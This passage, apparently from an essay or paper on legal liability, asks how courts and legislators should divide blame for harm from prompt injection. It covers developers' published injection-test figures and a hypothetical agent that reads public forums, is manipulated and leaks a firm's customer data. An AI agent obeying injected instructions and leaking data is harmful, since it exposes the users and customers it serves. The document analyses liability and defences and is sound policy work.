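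A second objection is that liability penalizes companies for disclosing the weaknesses they find. Anthropic published figures showing how often prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and a claimant could use them to prove that the company knew of the danger. A claimant would have no such figures to use against a company that ran no tests.

A developer can be liable for a weakness it did not know about. A negligent developer is liable for what it should have discovered, and under the EU directive its actual knowledge is irrelevant to the state-of-the-art defence. The public may not be more lenient towards an ignorant developer either, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed it about as much as the one that knew.

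The law gives some protection to developers that fix problems. American federal courts do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, and under the EU directive, releasing an update does not by itself make the previous version defective. But developers in the United States still have some reason to avoid testing, because juries can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a danger, and a company's own published tests are good evidence that it knew of one. Legislators could reduce this incentive by making adequate testing a duty in itself.

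The third objection is that users and attackers also make choices. They do, but the law allows a developer to be liable alongside them. The user's share of liability should depend on what she knew and could control. Kretschmer and colleagues suggest dividing liability between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. They distinguish deliberate manipulation of a system's data from changes in the world that make the data outdated.

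Prompt injection involves deliberate manipulation, but the developer can limit the damage by making the model harder to fool, and the deployer can limit it by restricting which files and accounts the model can reach. If the developer had plainly told the firm's owner to keep customer data away from an agent that reads public forums, and had given her an easy way to do so, much of the fault for the leak would be hers. If the agent had access to all her files by default and the warning was on page 40 of a technical document, most of the fault would be the developer's.
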